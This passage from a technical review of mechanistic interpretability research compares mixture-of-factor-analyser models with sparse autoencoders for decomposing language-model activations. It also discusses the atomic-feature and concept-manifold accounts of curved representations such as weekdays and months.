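where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density and $\pi_k$ is the share of all activations that belong to region $k$. It then estimates $z$ for the most responsible region, which splits the activation into a centre $\mu_k$ and a local offset $W_k \hat z$.

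For example, let two equally common regions have centres $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$, with $W_1 = (0, 2)^\top$, $W_2 = (2, 0)^\top$ and a noise variance of 1. The activation $(9, 3)$ almost certainly belongs to the first region. Its estimated factor is $\hat z = 1.2$, so the mixture represents it as the centre $(10, 0)$ plus the offset $(0, 2.4)$. An SAE with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would represent it as $9(1, 0) + 3(0, 1)$. In the mixture, movement along $(0, 1)$ reflects the factor in the first region but only noise in the second.

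The individual columns of $W_k$ need not match concepts, because rotating the factors leaves $C_k$ unchanged. Only the subspace they span is meaningful.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. They used 100 million activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region in Llama covered genres of fiction. Moving an activation towards the region's centre promoted words such as "thriller" and "sitcom", and the region's local directions promoted narrower groups, such as fantasy or detective stories. Another region covered the single token "National", with directions for sports leagues, historic registers and government committees.

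Many concepts spanned several regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering labelled concepts, represents each concept by the one region that responds to it most consistently, so it could miss much of a concept that spans several.

Shafran and colleagues observed that adding one of a region's directions often promoted a related subtheme even when the activation lay outside that region. This suggests that the local directions are less local than the model assumes, because the global view predicts that a direction will work outside its own region. They offer this observation only as qualitative evidence.

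### How interpretable the parts are

Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method, split them into parts and judged whether each part made sense in context. Their score is the combined length of the interpretable parts divided by the combined length of all parts. It averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for publicly available SAEs.

This gap is hard to interpret because the two methods were tested differently. An SAE latent counted as interpretable if a language model judged that its existing description on the website Neuronpedia related to the text. For a mixture's local offset, annotators compared the activation's ten nearest neighbours within the region with the ten farthest points. The offset counted as interpretable if the activation and its neighbours shared a concept that the farthest points mostly lacked.

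The second test seems much easier. Neighbouring activations often share a theme, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, and annotators could look for whatever theme was there. But a latent's description had to fit a text that the person who wrote the description had never seen, so a latent could fail because of a poor description even if its direction had a clear meaning.

The score also weights parts by length, which favours a method that puts most of an activation into one interpretable part. If the centre has length 9 and the offset has length 1, an interpretable centre guarantees a score of at least 0.9. The centre also includes whatever all activations have in common. An SAE usually puts this into a constant, which the score leaves out. A fairer comparison would use the same procedure for both methods and include a control, such as ordinary clusters of activations.

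### Where the model stores a country or an answer's position

The localisation tests give more evidence about what the network uses. They come from MIB, a benchmark in which a method must find the part of an activation that carries a given variable and change the model's behaviour by intervening on it. Three of the four variables are an entity's continent, country and language. The fourth is a pointer that records the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

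For the mixtures, a learned mask selected the useful centres and local directions. The benchmark evaluates SAE latents and principal components in a similar way. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses labelled examples to train one linear subspace for the variable. These are the accuracies for Gemma-2-2B, in per cent:

| Variable | SAE | Principal components | Mixture | Mixture, centres only | One factor analyser | DAS |
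|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 86 | same as mixture | 84.2 |
| Country | 56.1 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 59 | same as mixture | 67.7 |
| Language | 58.9 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 64 | same as mixture | 69.7 |
| Answer pointer | 64.9 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 35.0 | 92.0 |

The mixture beat the SAE on every variable, by 5 to 11 percentage points in Llama. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures (25 to 250 regions) on the benchmark's own training data and reported the best settings, but took the SAE scores from the benchmark's original publication.

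#### The ablation

Restricting the mask to the centres barely changed accuracy on the three attributes but reduced accuracy on the pointer from 80% to 39%. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the region captures attributes such as the country, while the pointer depends on variation within a region.

However, they also tried a single factor analyser, which has one centre and one set of directions for all activations, and it did as well as the mixture on the three attributes. A small global subspace therefore captures a country as well as the regions do, so these results are not evidence that the country's representation is local.

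The pointer looks like better evidence for the local view because the single factor analyser reached only 35%, but that analyser may have had too few directions. It had 25 or 50, the same number as one region of the mixture, while the whole mixture had 100 or 250 regions and therefore at least 2,500 directions.

The other columns support this explanation. A mask on the principal components, which are the same for every activation, reached 77.9%, almost as high as the mixture. In Llama, the principal components did better than the mixture, 74.3% to 70.5%. DAS, which also uses one linear subspace for all inputs, reached about 92% in both models, so the pointer evidently has a good global representation.

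This is compatible with the drop to 39%. Suppose the activations are $(10g, p)$, where $g$ is $\pm 1$ depending on the topic and $p$, the pointer, is $\pm 1$ depending on the answer's position. A mixture with two regions will put their centres at $(10, 0)$ and $(-10, 0)$. The centres identify the topic but contain no information about the pointer, even though the single direction $(0, 1)$ reads it in both regions. The ablation shows that the pointer varies within regions, but a researcher would have to compare the local subspaces to find out whether its direction differs between regions.

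### Steering towards a region's centre

To steer with a mixture, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way to a region's centre:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k = x + \alpha(\mu_k - x).$$

For SAEs and differences of means, they added a multiple of the direction as usual. They tried 15 strengths for each method. A language model gave the output two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how well it expressed the target concept and one for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength.

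The mixtures beat SAEs and differences of means in most settings. Their median score was roughly double in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's earlier layer. The mixtures did worse than ReFT-r1, a supervised method that trains a steering direction for each concept, and worse than naming the concept in the prompt.

The displacement $\mu_k - x$ depends on the starting point, as in input-dependent steering. But every trial used the same prompt, "I think that", so for a given centre the displacement at the end of the prompt was always the same vector. The experiment therefore can't show whether a fixed vector would have failed from other starting points. The mixture's advantage may come partly from subtracting $x$, which removes some of the original content. When Shafran and colleagues added multiples of the centre without subtracting $x$, the average score in one Gemma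 layer fell from 0.24 to 0.12.

The methods also had different targets. The target for each mixture centre was a description based on its own most likely contexts. The SAE latents and the differences of means both used the latents' Neuronpedia descriptions, some of which may have been vaguer or harder to express.

### Why a good local model doesn't imply local computation

A mixture can describe activations well even if the network uses one global dictionary. In the earlier example of strata, 1,000 features with two active at a time produced 499,500 quarter-planes. A mixture with one region per quarter-plane would fit perfectly, and each region would have its own directions, even though the network would have only 1,000 features with fixed meanings.

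A mixture, in turn, needs a separate region for every combination of concepts that it doesn't treat as local variation. If a text has one of ten topics and one of ten styles, a mixture may need 100 regions, whereas a dictionary that adds a topic vector to a style vector needs only 20 vectors. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this on synthetic data, in which each activation was the sum of points from a few lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. They measured how much of each shape's contribution a method recovered, where 1 is perfect. The mixture scored about 0.38 and a standard SAE about 0.53. When they let the mixture add contributions from several of its subspaces, its score rose to about 0.88. The subspaces were mostly right, and most of the error came from assigning each activation to only one region.

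The researchers had built the data from sums, so a mixture was bound to do poorly on it, and the result doesn't establish that language models work this way. Their own method, which adds up a few small blocks of directions, scored 0.93 to 0.97. They then applied it to image models, where most of the concepts it found had two to four dimensions.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Shafran and colleagues state that SAEs reconstructed activations better in all settings, but in their figures the largest mixture has lower error in two of the four layers. In Llama, the mixture's mean squared error was lower than the SAE's at layer 8 (0.004 compared with 0.023) but higher at layer 22 (0.045 compared with 0.038). Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained both methods on layer 19 in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). Their mixture explained about 55% of the variance, while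 their SAEs explained at least 84%. Mixtures also do poorly on activations unlike the training data, because they have to assign every activation to some region even if none fits.

### The atomic-feature hypothesis

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a strong version of the global view. They assume that a model's representation of every text is exactly a weighted sum of directions from one dictionary of $M$ directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. No feature has a negative strength, and at most $K$ features are active at once. They call these features atoms. They also require any $2K$ of the directions to be clearly linearly independent, so that two different sets of active features can't produce the same representation.

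Under these assumptions, they prove that the dictionary is essentially unique if texts contain every combination of $K$ atoms at enough different strengths. No other dictionary that meets the same independence requirement and describes every text exactly can use fewer than $K$ features per text. Such a dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions would need at least $2K$ features for some texts.

The theorem doesn't show that atoms exist, and the instability of SAEs seems to count against them. Peng and colleagues' answer is that a small SAE learns only the most common atoms. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active and $T(m)$ the combined probability of all atoms except the $m$ most common. They prove that a well-trained SAE with $m$ latents and the right sparsity recovers every atom for which

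$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant, as long as no two atoms nearly always occur together. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the atoms that smaller ones found and add rarer ones.

#### Testing the predictions

SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents were trained on about 90 million texts, using two embedding models that each turn a whole text into one vector. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE.

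Comparing SAEs trained on different kinds of text gives more direct evidence on the dispute. If a feature's direction depended on the kind of text, these SAEs should learn different directions. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections, including one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of collections, whereas for principal components the median was 1% and the maximum 15%. Results were similar (22% to 61%) when a match required two latents to be active on the same texts. This is good evidence that many directions have the same meaning in different collections. The unmatched directions may represent features that are rare in one collection, or they may be local.

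In at least one case, feature splitting came from limits on the SAE, not from features that depend on context. The smallest SAE had a latent that was active on almost all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent detected only 24% of words beginning with "ab", and a separate latent detected 87% of them. The separate latent's direction was roughly 0.85 times the atom for "ab" plus 0.36 times the atom for "a". With 131,072 latents, the general latent detected 95% of the "ab" words, and a separate "ab" latent remained. The general latent also stopped missing these words when the smaller SAEs could use more latents per text.

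Such mixtures, which Peng and colleagues call molecules, can also make a latent seem to change meaning. One latent was active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, but the largest SAE had separate latents for these topics. This supports the earlier suggestion that BERT's neuron 221 might be a fixed mixture of several global features.

All of this depends on treating the latents of the largest SAE as atoms, although they may be mixtures too. The experiments cover only embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

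#### Rebuilding curves from features

Peng and colleagues argue that fixed directions can produce curved structures, such as the ring of weekdays, which seem to contradict the hypothesis. This can happen if neighbouring features are often active together. They embedded all 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", and kept only the activity of 12 latents related to months. The main directions of variation in these 12 numbers showed a curved arrangement like the one in the original embeddings. Eight colour latents gave the same result for 374 colours.

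The months can form a ring even if their 12 directions are all perpendicular. Suppose a date activates its own month's latent at strength 1 and the two neighbouring months' latents at 0.5. The squared distance between two dates is then 1 if their months are adjacent, 2.5 if they are two months apart and 3 if they are further apart. If each date activated only its own month's latent, every pair of months would be equally far apart, so there would be no ring.

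This shows that a ring is compatible with global features. It's weaker evidence that the ring comes from them, because the researchers picked the latents and filtered the colours after exploring the data. A latent for January could also detect one part of a ring that the network represents as a whole.

### Latents as patches of a curve

Bhalla and colleagues favour this second interpretation. They model an activation as a sum of points from several curved shapes, called concept manifolds, each of which lies in its own small subspace. A global direction is the special case in which the shape is a straight ray.

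An SAE could capture such a shape with a few latents whose directions span its subspace and which are all active at every point, or it could tile the shape, using different latents for different patches. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and examined years, weekdays, temperatures, colours and other continuous concepts. The SAEs mostly did something in between, with many partly redundant latents covering overlapping patches. Rebuilding a shape took more latents than its subspace has dimensions.

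Individual latents were active over limited ranges. For example, different latents dominated near different days of the week. Some year latents were active every ten years and seemed to represent the last digit. These could be one side of a helix that turns once per decade, but they aren't patches of a straight timeline.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with a single latent is often unreliable because moving in a straight line soon leaves the curve. Moving the activation gradually from the centre of one group to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the output smoothly.

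On this account, "day of the week" has no global direction, for the same reason as the seasons in the earlier example. But a latent for Tuesday can still mean "near Tuesday" in every text. The concept is curved, but this doesn't make any direction's meaning depend on the topic or the conversation.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts expect latents for individual months, so finding such latents can't decide between them. They make different predictions about four other measurements:

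- **Larger dictionaries.** If latents are patches, a larger SAE can keep cutting the curve into finer pieces. If they are atoms, the cutting should stop once the SAE has found them all. Temperature would be a better test than months, whose names could give both accounts the same natural boundaries.
- **Angles between related latents.** Peng and colleagues expect large SAEs to separate shared components from specific ones. The median cosine between their latents for "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. But prefixes don't form a curve, and neighbouring patches of a curve in a small subspace should still have similar directions.
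- **Agreement between SAEs.** A curve can be cut up in many equally good ways, so the patches should differ between SAEs even if the curve is the same. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found weak agreement between the directions of different SAEs but strong agreement about the arrangement of points on a given curve. Peng and colleagues found more agreement between directions, but they compared SAEs of the same type on different models.
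- **The number of dimensions.** A flat ring of months needs only two dimensions. The atomic hypothesis forbids this if six or more atoms can be active at once, because the 12 month directions then have to be linearly independent. In the example with perpendicular directions and overlapping months, the two main directions of variation contain only about half of the variance, whereas on a flat ring they contain all of it.

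On the last point, Bhalla and colleagues report that a few principal components describe their curves well, which fits their account somewhat better. Nobody has yet made these comparisons on the same model with the same SAEs.

Neither account predicts that a feature's direction will change from one context to another, and the experiments on curves barely test whether it does. Bhalla and colleagues used a single sentence template for most of their concepts, such as "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside". Measuring how a model represents the same temperatures in a recipe, a medical report and a weather forecast would show whether the curve occupies the same subspace in all three.
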